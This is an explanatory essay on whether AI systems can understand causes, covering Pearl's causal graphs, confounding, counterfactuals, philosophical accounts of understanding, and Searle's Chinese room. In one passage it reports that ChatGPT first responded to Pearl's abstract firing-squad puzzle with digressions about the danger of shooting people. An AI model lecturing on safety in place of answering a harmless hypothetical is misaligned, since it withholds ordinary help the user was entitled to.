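# Whether AI systems can understand causes, and what understanding requires

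## What is meant by saying that AI does not understand causes?

Most of the AI systems that people talk to today are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason in steps or use tools. Critics often say that these systems find patterns in data without understanding what causes what, and many add that people must therefore check the systems' output. This criticism is older than chatbots, and its best-known form comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the 1980s he developed methods for computers to reason with probabilities, and by the 1990s he had turned to the mathematics of cause and effect. He won the Turing Award in 2011, largely for his work on probability.

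In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that the achievements of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, amount to "just curve fitting". A statistician fits a curve by drawing a line through a scatter of points, and on Pearl's account a neural network does the same with a far more complicated curve. He was impressed by how many problems the method had solved, but objected that fitting a curve could not show, for example, what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Mackenzie compared learning programs to an owl that catches rats by noticing where they run, without knowing why they run there.

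People still make this claim. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, a podcast episode from January, Harris (2026) discussed with Pearl why language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence. In *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) presented a line from the 2018 book as a quote of the day in November, which at least shows that an editor expected readers to recognise the complaint. Academic writers are more careful. In the philosophy article *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) starts from Pearl's premises and concludes that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, but acknowledges that other researchers disagree. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang leaves open whether the strongest models reason causally or match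 patterns.

### Causes, context and meaning

People who say that AI "doesn't really understand" may be denying any of several things.

The claim can mean that AI systems lack a grasp of causes, which is Pearl's complaint. A system may register that fever and malaria go together without representing malaria as the cause of the fever. Such a system could diagnose well and still have no basis for saying whether bringing down the fever would cure the malaria.

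Another thing AI is said to lack is a grasp of context, meaning the situation in which someone will use an answer, including its purpose, the stakes, and the facts nobody thought to mention. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey of the dispute, gives examples from older systems. Face-recognition software has no concept of faces as parts of bodies, and self-driving software misses the eye contact that drivers and pedestrians use to avoid collisions. A model with good causal knowledge can still lack this grasp of context. It might correctly describe how a drug lowers blood pressure but give bad advice because it missed that the person asking already takes another drug for the same thing.

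The third is a grasp of what words mean. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, because it has no experience of what the words describe. In their example, a language model can use the word "tickle" properly but has never felt a tickle, and on this view understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation.

A program can reason about causes without understanding the things it is reasoning about. For example, a simple program given a diagram of who obeys whom in a firing squad can work out who would live or die under various changes without any notion of what death is. Pearl would count that as real progress on causes. Tiehen contrasts him with John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program can never amount to understanding. A causal model represents which things influence which and what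 would follow from changing them. Pearl thinks computers that start with such a model can reason about causes perfectly well, and he objects to systems that start without one.

Denying that AI understands causes can also be a reason to deny it other abilities, as in Tiehen's article. Tiehen treats the ability to attribute mental states to people as a causal theory, with clauses such as "belief and desire combine to cause action", so a system with no grasp of causes would have no grasp of belief. On the account Tiehen adopts, asserting something means intending to cause a belief in a listener. A system without causal understanding therefore cannot assert anything, and its sentences lack the meaning that a speaker gives to words. If language models do grasp causes, this argument gives no reason to deny that they can grasp belief, make assertions or give their words meaning.

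### How developers train a language model, and what a score shows

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages in making a chatbot. In the first, pretraining, a neural network takes in a stretch of text and estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one) given the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm compares the estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the numerical weights of the network's connections to reduce the error. It repeats this across text and code that often run to trillions of words. Given "To be or not to", the pretrained network puts most of its probability on "be". At this point it continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train it on sample conversations and then on responses that people have ranked. Many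 current models are further trained to work through problems step by step and to operate software. When someone uses the model, it produces a token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text as input for the next token.

The fact that a model predicts words does not show that it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out posttraining, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a description of what the system does. Natural selection, for example, produced the eye by favouring whatever left more offspring, but that does not describe what an eye does. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out what its weights compute.

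A system can score well on a test of understanding without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Performance is how well a system scores on a task, while competence is the underlying ability that people take the score to show. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, a language model that is small and old by present standards, took a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to pick the statement that fit this argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. It scored close to human level on the test. A research group then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right choice. When the group altered the items to remove this cue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random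 guessing.

Researchers call a cue of this kind a shortcut. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell makes the same point with a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its questioners' body language. An AI system can also score well without the ability if its training text included the test items or close variants of them, which is called contamination.

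Taken to its extreme, this suspicion is that a system could hold a list of every question with its answer and understand nothing. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that the list would be impossibly long. With only ten yes-or-no variables there are roughly 30 million possible causal questions, so anything that answers them reliably must have some compact way of working answers out. Language models are not such lists. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some passages word for word, but only to a limited extent, and that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. The more serious sceptical position is that models do well on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and poorly elsewhere. Mitchell and Krakauer add that very large models may exploit correlations too subtle for any tester to notice. That worry is reasonable, but without limits it would make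 every possible test result worthless, so a sceptic who relies on it should say what would count as evidence of understanding.

A bad score is also ambiguous, because a model may have the ability being tested and fail for an unrelated reason, just as a person who can add may get a sum wrong because the question was badly worded. As remedies, Millière and Buckner recommend experiments with new material and careful controls, and direct study of the internal mechanisms that produce the answers.

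### Seeing and doing: prayer, drought and rain

Pearl and others use causal graphs to specify exactly what a test of causal understanding should test. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. One example comes from Murcia, a city in the dry south-east of Spain.

For centuries the church in Murcia prayed for rain. Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan (2023), in *Praying for Rain*, compared church records of these prayers from 1600 to 1836 with mentions of significant rain in the town council's minutes, which the council kept independently of the church. Significant rain appeared in the minutes on about 0.2% of days. After adjusting for the time of year, the chance of significant rain on a given day was 0.144 percentage points (71%) higher if the church had prayed in the previous month.

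The prayers did not cause the rain. In Murcia, rain is least likely about two months after the last rainfall. The chance then rises, and late in a long dry spell it is roughly double that minimum. The church prayed during droughts and typically continued until rain fell. In 1782 the council asked for prayers on 8 January. Masses and a public procession followed over the next weeks, rain came on 13 February, and the church held a mass of thanksgiving on the 22nd.

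Tiehen uses this case to compare two graphs:

- Prayer → Rain
- Prayer ← Drought → Rain

In the second graph drought is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together although neither causes the other. (The arrow from drought to rain is shorthand. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues show that rain becomes likelier as a dry spell lengthens, which need not mean that dryness itself produces rain. For the question about prayer this makes no difference.)

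Someone who merely sees the church praying has good reason to expect rain. In symbols, P(Rain | Prayer) is greater than P(Rain), where the bar means "given that one observes". Someone who prays to get tomorrow's softball game rained out (Tiehen's example) has no such reason, because praying does not create a drought. Pearl writes the probability of rain given that somebody sets prayer from outside as P(Rain | do(Prayer)). Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. To work out its effect on a graph, one deletes every arrow pointing into the variable, fixes the variable's value, and leaves everything else alone. In the second graph, this removes the link between drought and prayer, so P(Rain | do(Prayer)) equals P(Rain).

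To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 days are drought days, and that the chance of rain is 4 in 1,000 on a drought day and 2 in 1,000 on any other day, whether or not anyone prays. Suppose also that the church prays on 10 of the drought days and 10 of the other 80 days. Half of all prayer days are then drought days, so the chance of rain on a prayer day is 3 in 1,000. If the church were instead ordered to pray every day, the chance of rain on a prayer day would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 in 1,000, the same as the overall chance of rain.

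That second sum is an instance of a general formula, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, states for any suitable set of confounders S:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

The formula takes how often the outcome follows the action within each state of the confounder, then averages those rates, weighting each by how common its state is. A person can sometimes use it to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data, which are records of what happened when nobody intervened. But the person needs the graph to know to adjust for drought. The records must also contain the right comparisons. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues model a religious leader who always prays once a dry spell has reached a certain length. The people in that model never see a long drought without prayer, so nothing they observe can contradict the belief that prayer works.

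### Three levels, and a firing squad

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate all three with a shop that sells toothpaste.

The lowest level is association. A shop can use its sales records to work out how likely a customer who bought toothpaste is to buy dental floss as well. The next level is intervention, such as predicting what will happen to floss sales if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Past sales at a high price may mislead, because the price may have been high during a shortage, when every other shop had raised it too. The top level is the counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. An example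 is whether a customer who bought toothpaste would have bought it at twice the price.

Even a perfect experiment may not settle a question about what would have happened otherwise. Pearl's medical example is the share of patients who recovered after treatment but would not have recovered without it. A trial can compare treated and untreated groups, but nobody can go back and leave a treated patient untreated.

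There is nevertheless an exact procedure for answering counterfactual questions, given a causal model. Pearl and Mackenzie's standard case is an execution. A court may order it. If it does, the captain signals, and two riflemen fire. Both obey without fail and never miss, and one shot is enough to kill. With 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not", the model is:

- Captain signals = Court orders
- Rifleman 1 shoots = Captain signals
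- Rifleman 2 shoots = Captain signals
- Prisoner dies = 1 if either rifleman shoots, otherwise 0

The prisoner is dead. Would he be alive if rifleman 1 had not shot? Pearl answers this question in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: use the evidence to work out the background facts. The prisoner died, so at least one rifleman shot. Riflemen shoot only on a signal, and the captain signals only on an order. So the court gave the order.
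2. Action: change the model as little as possible to make the supposition true. Strike out the equation for rifleman 1 and write "Rifleman 1 shoots = 0" in its place. The other equations stay as they were.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the background facts from the first step. The court ordered, the captain signalled, rifleman 2 shot. The prisoner would still be dead.

The order of the first two steps matters. Someone who first supposed that rifleman 1 did not shoot and then reasoned backwards with the original equations would conclude that the captain gave no signal and the prisoner is alive. The same words, "rifleman 1 does not shoot", therefore lead to different answers at the three levels. Let *p* be the probability that the court orders the execution.

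| Level | Question | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| Association | We see that rifleman 1 did not shoot. Is the prisoner dead? | 0 |
| Intervention | We stop rifleman 1 from shooting, before knowing whether there is an order. Will the prisoner die? | *p* |
| Counterfactual | The prisoner is dead. Would he have died if rifleman 1 had not shot? | 1 |

Records of such executions would include only cases where every event happened and cases where none did, so they would never show one rifleman firing while the other held back. Pearl has a general argument about what a learner can get from records like these, but in 2023 he revised how it applies to language models because text can itself contain causal information.

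### Which parts are conceptual and which empirical

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl described giving the firing-squad question to ChatGPT. Its first replies digressed into remarks about how dangerous it is to shoot people. After more prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the prisoner would still be dead, because the other soldier would have fired. It also supplied the technical term for an effect with more than one sufficient cause, overdetermination. Pearl gave this answer an A+, but said that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting all over again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

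Part of that verdict is empirical. Anyone can write new problems with the same graph and different words to check whether a model carries the reasoning over from riflemen to inoculations. Whether anything inside the network plays the part that the graph plays in Pearl's procedure is also a factual question, but it is harder to investigate. Researchers can alter the network's internal states and see whether its answers change accordingly. Pearl's 2023 remark was a prediction about one system from that year, and later systems may well behave differently.

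If a model passed both checks, someone could still say that it does not understand why the prisoner would be dead, because it has no experience of death, is not conscious, or does not care whether the answer is true. More test results would not persuade this person, because the disagreement is about what understanding requires. Philosophers have offered several accounts of that.

Mitchell and Krakauer end with both conceptual and empirical questions. They ask whether talk of understanding in language models is a category error, like asking what a number weighs, which is a mostly conceptual question. They also ask a mostly empirical one, whether the models form something like people's mental models even without physical experience. If they do not, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether enormous systems of correlations could still produce abilities equivalent to human understanding. Research could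 show that such abilities exist, but people would still have to decide whether the word "understanding" should apply to them, even if a "shortcut" worked everywhere. They might have good reasons for deciding one way.

Much of the public argument mixes the two sorts. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey did not define "non-trivial sense", so two researchers with the same expectations about what such a model could do may have given opposite answers.

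## What do philosophers say it takes to understand why something happens?

People can understand German, how to play the trumpet, or why the sky is blue. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa singles out understanding why, which he calls explanatory understanding because good explanations provide it. Critics who say that AI does not understand causes mean this kind of understanding. Philosophers usually contrast it with knowing that something is so. Someone who looks out of the window knows that it is raining, but may have no idea why.

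Understanding why comes in degrees. Khalifa imagines an atmospheric physicist, Susan, and her first-year student, Bill. Both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan understands it much better. How much understanding is enough depends on the context. Khalifa knows that pressing the pedal makes his car go. He says this counts as understanding why the car moves when he is driving around Vermont, but not by the standards of a repair shop. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a formal logic for such claims. It can express that a person understands why something is so to level 1, level 2 and so on, or understands it better than someone else does. The logic orders the levels but does not define what makes one more demanding than another. That requires an account of what understanding is, and philosophers have offered several.

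### Knowledge of causes

Aristotle held that to understand why something is so is to know its cause. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls him perhaps the most prominent defender of this view, which is still the dominant one in the philosophy of science. Aristotle's own standard was stricter, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he seems to have required people to see how observable facts follow from first principles. The philosopher Peter Lipton gave a modern version of the causal view, saying that moving from knowing that something happened to understanding why takes no "superknowledge, but simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes".

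Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, defends this view, but points out that someone can know all the relevant facts and still miss the cause. He imagines knowing that his son has hives and is struggling to breathe, and that his son has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. The obvious repair is to require knowledge of the connection, so that a person understands why *p* if they know that *p* because of *q*, for example that the boy is ill because he ate peanuts. Most philosophers who spell out the view do it this way, and they still discuss Duncan Pritchard's counterexample to it.

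### The house fire

Pritchard argues that someone can know what caused an event without understanding why it happened. In his example, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that faulty wiring caused it. The chief is a reliable source and the boy believes him, so the boy seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But Pritchard says the boy doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

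Alison Hills gives a similar example about reasons. Suppose eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and someone believes this only because a trustworthy person said so. If a friend asks whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions, this person may be unable to answer.

Grimm replies that "knowing the cause" can mean two things, and he explains the difference with arithmetic. A person who reads off a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows the sum. If someone told them that the sum is necessarily 293, they would know that too, but without seeing for themselves that it could not be anything else. Similarly, the boy might just accept the chief's sentence and repeat it to his friends, or he might grasp how the fire depended on the wiring and realise that with sound wiring the house would still be standing. "Grasping" is a common word in this debate,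 and Grimm uses it to mean seeing how a change in one thing would, or would not, change another. A person who grasps a cause in this sense can answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What if things had been different?" questions.

On this view, a boy who grasps that much has some understanding of the fire, and the chief has a lot more. Grimm thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, because he knows it's the onions and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds cause this understands it better, and could predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. But if only the chemist understood, one could ask why chemistry is deep enough to count as understanding, and people would lose most of the understanding they ordinarily think they have.

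This is persuasive about degrees of understanding, but it sets the lowest degree very low. A boy who heard that the house burned down "because of the blorp" could tell from the word "because" that without the blorp there would have been no fire. Grimm comes close to conceding this. He suspects that nobody can really believe a causal statement without realising that much, and that anyone who seemed to would only be parroting it. He thinks this helps his case, since it would mean that nobody can know a cause without at least some understanding. He may be right, but a tester learns very little by asking what would have happened without the cause. Harder questions are more useful, such as whether the house would have burned down if the electricity had been off at the mains, or if the same wires had run through an empty concrete garage.

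Causal graphs make the difference clear. The boy's graph has a single arrow, Faulty wiring → Fire. The chief's might look like this:

- Faulty wiring → Overheating ← Current
- Overheating → Fire ← Dry timber

With the chief's graph, one can set the current to zero and work out that the wires would have stayed cool. The boy's graph has no variable for current, so he can't use it to work out what would have happened without one.

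### Learning causes from what others say

If the fire chief in Pritchard's case said the same sentence to an electrician, the electrician would understand at once. So the boy's problem can't be simply that he learned the cause from someone else. He lacks the knowledge of electricity he would need to use what the chief told him. Much of a language model's training text also consists of people stating causes, but Pritchard's case doesn't count against a system merely because it learns this way.

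Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding doesn't pass between people in the way that knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works but can't be sure that the students will understand it too. Hills explains this by saying that understanding is a skill, and people don't usually acquire skills by hearing about them. On the other side, if you ask a colleague why they are late and they say "traffic", you seem to understand why. Philosophers who use this example say that the listener must already have the right "conceptual scaffolding". Nearly everyone has it for traffic, but a child who is told what caused a house fire may not.

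What the case implies for a language model, then, is that a tester should find out whether it has the scaffolding. Can it combine a causal statement with other things it has learned, and answer questions that nobody has answered for it? The obvious questions about house wiring won't do, because the model has probably read the answers to them. (Whether a system that has never felt heat can know what "fire" means is a separate question.)

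Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can come to understand something by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader in a room full of falsified history books who happens to pick the only accurate one. The reader learns that the Comanches dominated the southern plains because of their superior horsemanship. Many philosophers would deny that the reader knows this, because almost any other book in the room would have been wrong. Kvanvig thinks the reader can still understand it, because the reader has fitted the facts together correctly. Others, including Grimm and Khalifa, don't think people can come to understand the world by sheer luck. Morita suggests that people care less about how someone came to understand something than about how someone came to know it. A language model learns by predicting text of very mixed quality. For Kvanvig's critics, it would matter whether that process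 reliably favours true explanations over popular false ones. This would matter less to Kvanvig if the model ended up with the right connections between facts.

### Abilities, explanations and connections

Hills thinks that understanding why consists of abilities, which she calls cognitive control. Suppose *p* is true because *q* is true. Someone who understands why *p* is true can explain why, can conclude that *p* is true after learning that *q* is, and can do the same in similar cases. In an example that Hannon reports, a student reads that Napoleon was well organized, tactically astute and ruthless, and concludes that he was a great military leader. The student can explain why Napoleon was a great leader, and also why Wellington and Marlborough were good commanders.

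Some philosophers reply that these abilities are nothing special. Emily Sullivan argues that even plain knowledge takes ability. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. Khalifa similarly calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more than knowledge, but both accept that people who understand have such abilities, so a tester can look for them without settling the dispute.

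Khalifa's own account is that understanding why something is so means grasping a correct explanation of it. For *q* to be a correct explanation of *p*, *p* must be at least approximately true and *q* must make a difference to it, as the wavelength of blue light does to the colour of the sky: had it been longer, the sky would have been a different colour. The explanation must also meet reasonable requirements about what exists, and whatever standards apply in the field in question. People understand a thing better as they grasp more of what Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus, meaning all the correct explanations of the thing and the relations between them. In the firing squad example, someone might know that either rifleman's shot was enough to kill the prisoner but not that both riflemen obey the same captain. This person has two correct explanations of the death, but couldn't say what would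 have happened if the captain had given no signal.

Michael Strevens, whose slogan is "No understanding without explanation", gives logic a larger role. On his view, people first grasp that a conclusion follows from certain premises. If the argument is of the right sort, the way the conclusion follows mirrors the way the cause produces the effect. A written derivation can then help someone grasp a causal process, much as a street map helps them grasp the layout of Manhattan. This view is fairly favorable to systems that work in text, although a system can also write out a derivation by copying it.

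According to Kvanvig, understanding a subject mainly means grasping how pieces of information about it fit together through explanatory and conceptual connections. He also requires truth, because conspiracy theories fit together too and give their believers a strong sense of understanding.

Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. As Wei summarises the idea, a person who understands something has a compact representation from which they can recover the facts they need, rather than a long list of separate facts. In the firing squad, the court either gives the order or does not, and we can leave each of the other four variables alone, force it to happen or prevent it, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 situations. One person could memorise what happens to the prisoner in each situation, and another could work it out from the model's four equations. Both would give the same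 answers, so a tester who thinks understanding is compression may have to look inside the system. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz have done something like this for language models, in an account with three tiers of understanding.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

Most philosophers say that understanding why a particular thing happened requires being right about what caused it. Pritchard points out that people who think an arsonist burned their house down, when the wiring caused the fire, don't understand why it burned down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a self-proclaimed psychic who sees someone trip and believes that he caused it. The belief makes sense to him because his friends and family have been playing along with his delusion, but he still doesn't understand why the person tripped.

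Science makes this harder, because scientists often explain things with claims that are not strictly true. For example, the ideal gas law describes a gas that doesn't exist. Linda Zagzebski mentions the standard figure for how fast objects fall towards the Earth in a vacuum, which ignores the gravity of everything except the Earth. She thinks that for most purposes people understand more by believing this figure than they would by believing the far more complicated truth.

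Catherine Elgin argues that a person can understand a subject to some degree even if their central beliefs about it are false. One of her examples is a second-grader who thinks that humans descended from apes. The child has some grasp of evolution, though biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Another is Copernicus, who claimed that the Earth travels around the Sun in a circle. This is false, yet his theory was a major advance in understanding the planets.

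If understanding didn't require any truth, the results would be strange. Two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand a subject equally well, and a coherent drug-induced delusion could count as understanding real events. It would also be hard to explain why students who get bad grades say "I thought I understood this" rather than "I used to understand this". But understanding can't require every belief to be true either, because then an expert who made one small mistake wouldn't understand their field.

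Pritchard responds by distinguishing accepting a claim from believing it. Physicists use the ideal gas law while knowing that it is an idealisation, so they needn't have any false beliefs about gases. A physicist who took it for the literal truth would understand gases less well. This works for the gas law but less well for Copernicus, who presumably believed what he said about circles, or for the second-grader. It seems better to say that they were partly right. Copernicus was right that the Earth moves around the Sun, which explains why the planets sometimes appear to move backwards in the sky. Khalifa leaves room for several positions. Scientific realists can require explanations to be approximately true. Antirealists can require only that explanations get everything observable right, so they would not mind if a machine's explanations met that standard but mentioned things that don't exist.

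Pritchard's distinction also suggests testing whether an AI system can say when a causal model will mislead. The firing-squad model, for example, is an idealisation, since real riflemen sometimes miss, and a person who understands the model can say when it will mislead.

Some philosophers go further and say that a person can understand why something happened without believing the explanation. Wilkenfeld imagines an expert who has a detailed and correct model of how failed O-ring seals made the space shuttle *Challenger* explode. After a deliberate cover-up, the expert is only about 30% confident that the seals were to blame. Wilkenfeld says the expert still understands why the shuttle exploded. Hannon doubts this, because the expert, if asked why it exploded, would either say he didn't understand or name the wrong cause. A language model might likewise contain a good causal model but give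 a bad explanation when asked for one, and philosophers would probably disagree in the same way about whether it understands.

### From accounts to tests

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They say it would not satisfy scientists, who also want to know how the predictions come about. They also say that a computer finding the best possible battery material would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the principles behind the material elsewhere.

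Krenn and colleagues take their definition of understanding from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On that account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can tell that heating a sealed container of it will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on context, so a theory that is intelligible to one group of scientists might not be to another.

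From this Krenn and colleagues derive two conditions, either of which they consider sufficient for saying that a machine has gained scientific understanding:

1. It can recognise qualitative consequences of a theory without exact computation, and use them in a new context.
2. It can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

Krenn and colleagues also propose a test. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish between the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. As of 2022, Krenn and colleagues had found no machine that had gained new scientific understanding by itself, either in the literature or in the accounts they collected from dozens of scientists.

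Meeting the condition about transferring understanding does not by itself show that the teacher understands, because a good textbook can leave a student understanding a theory but understands nothing itself. The full test deals with this by having the referee question the teacher too. A harder problem is that a machine might understand something that no human student could follow. Krenn and colleagues believe that explaining it should always be possible, even if the machine's understanding is far beyond that of human experts. Burnyeat's doubts about transmitting understanding give some reason to question this. But since the conditions are only meant to be sufficient, failing to teach somebody would not prove that the machine lacked understanding.

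Krenn and colleagues also set aside whether the machine's explanation is true. A machine that explained phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, might do very well on their test. It would understand phlogiston theory, as a historian of chemistry might, but it would not understand why things burn. To test whether a machine understands why something happens, the referee would also have to check the theory against the world.

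Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by answers to questions. They think that once someone has all the behavioural evidence, there is nothing further to find out about whether a system understands. One first fixes a scope, meaning a set of questions *Q* with a probability for each. Every answer gets a score *S* between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". "I don't know" is a poor answer to 1 + 1, but a good one to an open problem. A system understands the scope if

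- its average score is at least the passing grade: E[S(q, answer)] ≥ PG
- it rarely gives ridiculous answers: P(S(q, answer) = 0) ≤ RID

They suggest a passing grade of about 0.7. The limit on ridiculous answers is much stricter. To have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system can have a rate of ridiculous answers (RID) of only about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Checking this takes many questions. A system that gave ridiculous answers at exactly that rate would still have about a 60% chance of giving none in 1,000 random questions, so passing a test of that length is only weak evidence. Its chance of giving none in 10,000 is under 1%. If people mark the answers at $10 each, 10,000 questions cost $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

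Explanations can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose that half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system states its procedure for multiplying. A tester who has checked the procedure can use all the remaining questions on literature. But this assumes that the system really used the procedure it stated and would use it reliably in future. Leyton-Brown and Shoham themselves give an example of a language model producing convincing but worthless explanations. In 2024 they judged that the language models of the time did not understand anything beyond very narrow subjects, such as capital cities, but anyone can apply their definition to newer models.

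Their definition doesn't mention causes, so whether it requires a system to understand them depends on which questions are in the scope. If the scope contained only questions about which customers buy floss with their toothpaste, a system could pass without representing any causes. A test of whether a system understands why something happens would have to include questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and the other accounts can help us choose them.

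| Account | What to look for in a machine |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes (Grimm) | Right answers to what-if questions that go beyond what the word "because" implies |
| Ability (Hills) | Explanations and conclusions in similar cases that the system has not met before |
| Correct explanation (Khalifa, Strevens) | A true explanation, and a grasp of how it relates to other true explanations |
| Connections (Kvanvig) | True answers that fit together across a whole subject |
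| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | A compact model inside the system from which it works out its answers |
| Intelligible theory (de Regt and Dieks) | Rough predictions from a theory in a new setting, without exact calculation |

In practice these tests will often agree, since a system with a good compact model of house wiring would probably do well on all of them. They give different results for the oracle. Many experiments are interventions, so an oracle that could predict the result of every experiment would do extremely well on Woodward's what-if questions. It could not answer all of them, because even perfect experiments don't always settle what would have happened in a particular past case. For a scope made up of predictions about experiments, it would fully meet Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition. Krenn and colleagues would say that it had not shown scientific understanding, because it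 offers no theory and explains nothing. Someone could still rely on the oracle to find out whether a new drug will work, but a researcher deciding what to try next would have to ask it about one drug after another.

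## Does understanding need consciousness or contact with the world?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham would say that a machine understands a subject if its answers are good enough. John Searle thought that a computer that merely runs a program understands nothing, however good its answers are. Other critics object only to systems that learn from text, because those systems never encounter the things that words stand for. Neither objection is about causes in particular.

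### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, even though this isn't stated in the story.

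Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room and doing the program's work by hand. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass back, and he goes only by their shapes. He doesn't know it, but the sheets contain a story and some questions, and he is handing out answers. Eventually the answers are so good that nobody outside can tell them from a native speaker's. Searle still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. His argument goes roughly like this:

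1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on which program is running, so he draws the same conclusion about all of them. He applies it even to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, because a man could do the same job by opening and closing valves on water pipes without understanding Chinese. He says programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they have rules for handling symbols, but the symbols mean something only to the people who write the program or read its output.

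The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like systems and must come from biological processes. Searle still thought machines could understand. He thought people are machines that do, and that Martians made of different stuff might too, but he denied that having the right program could be sufficient for understanding.

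Searle's critics in Berkeley rejected the first premise. Their view, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of what runs the program, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that his head now contains a second, Chinese-speaking system, Searle says it knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

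This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Someone's immune system, for example, can recognise a virus they have never heard of. So the man's failure to understand doesn't prove that nothing inside him understands. Searle's better point is that his critics' only reason to believe the second system understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what they are arguing about. But his own evidence is only that the man notices no understanding when he thinks about it in English, and if someone asked in Chinese whether he understands, they would get a fluent reply that he does.

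The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see with a camera and move about. Searle answers that people who make this reply concede that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera, and others move the robot's arms. He doesn't know this, and he is still only matching shapes.

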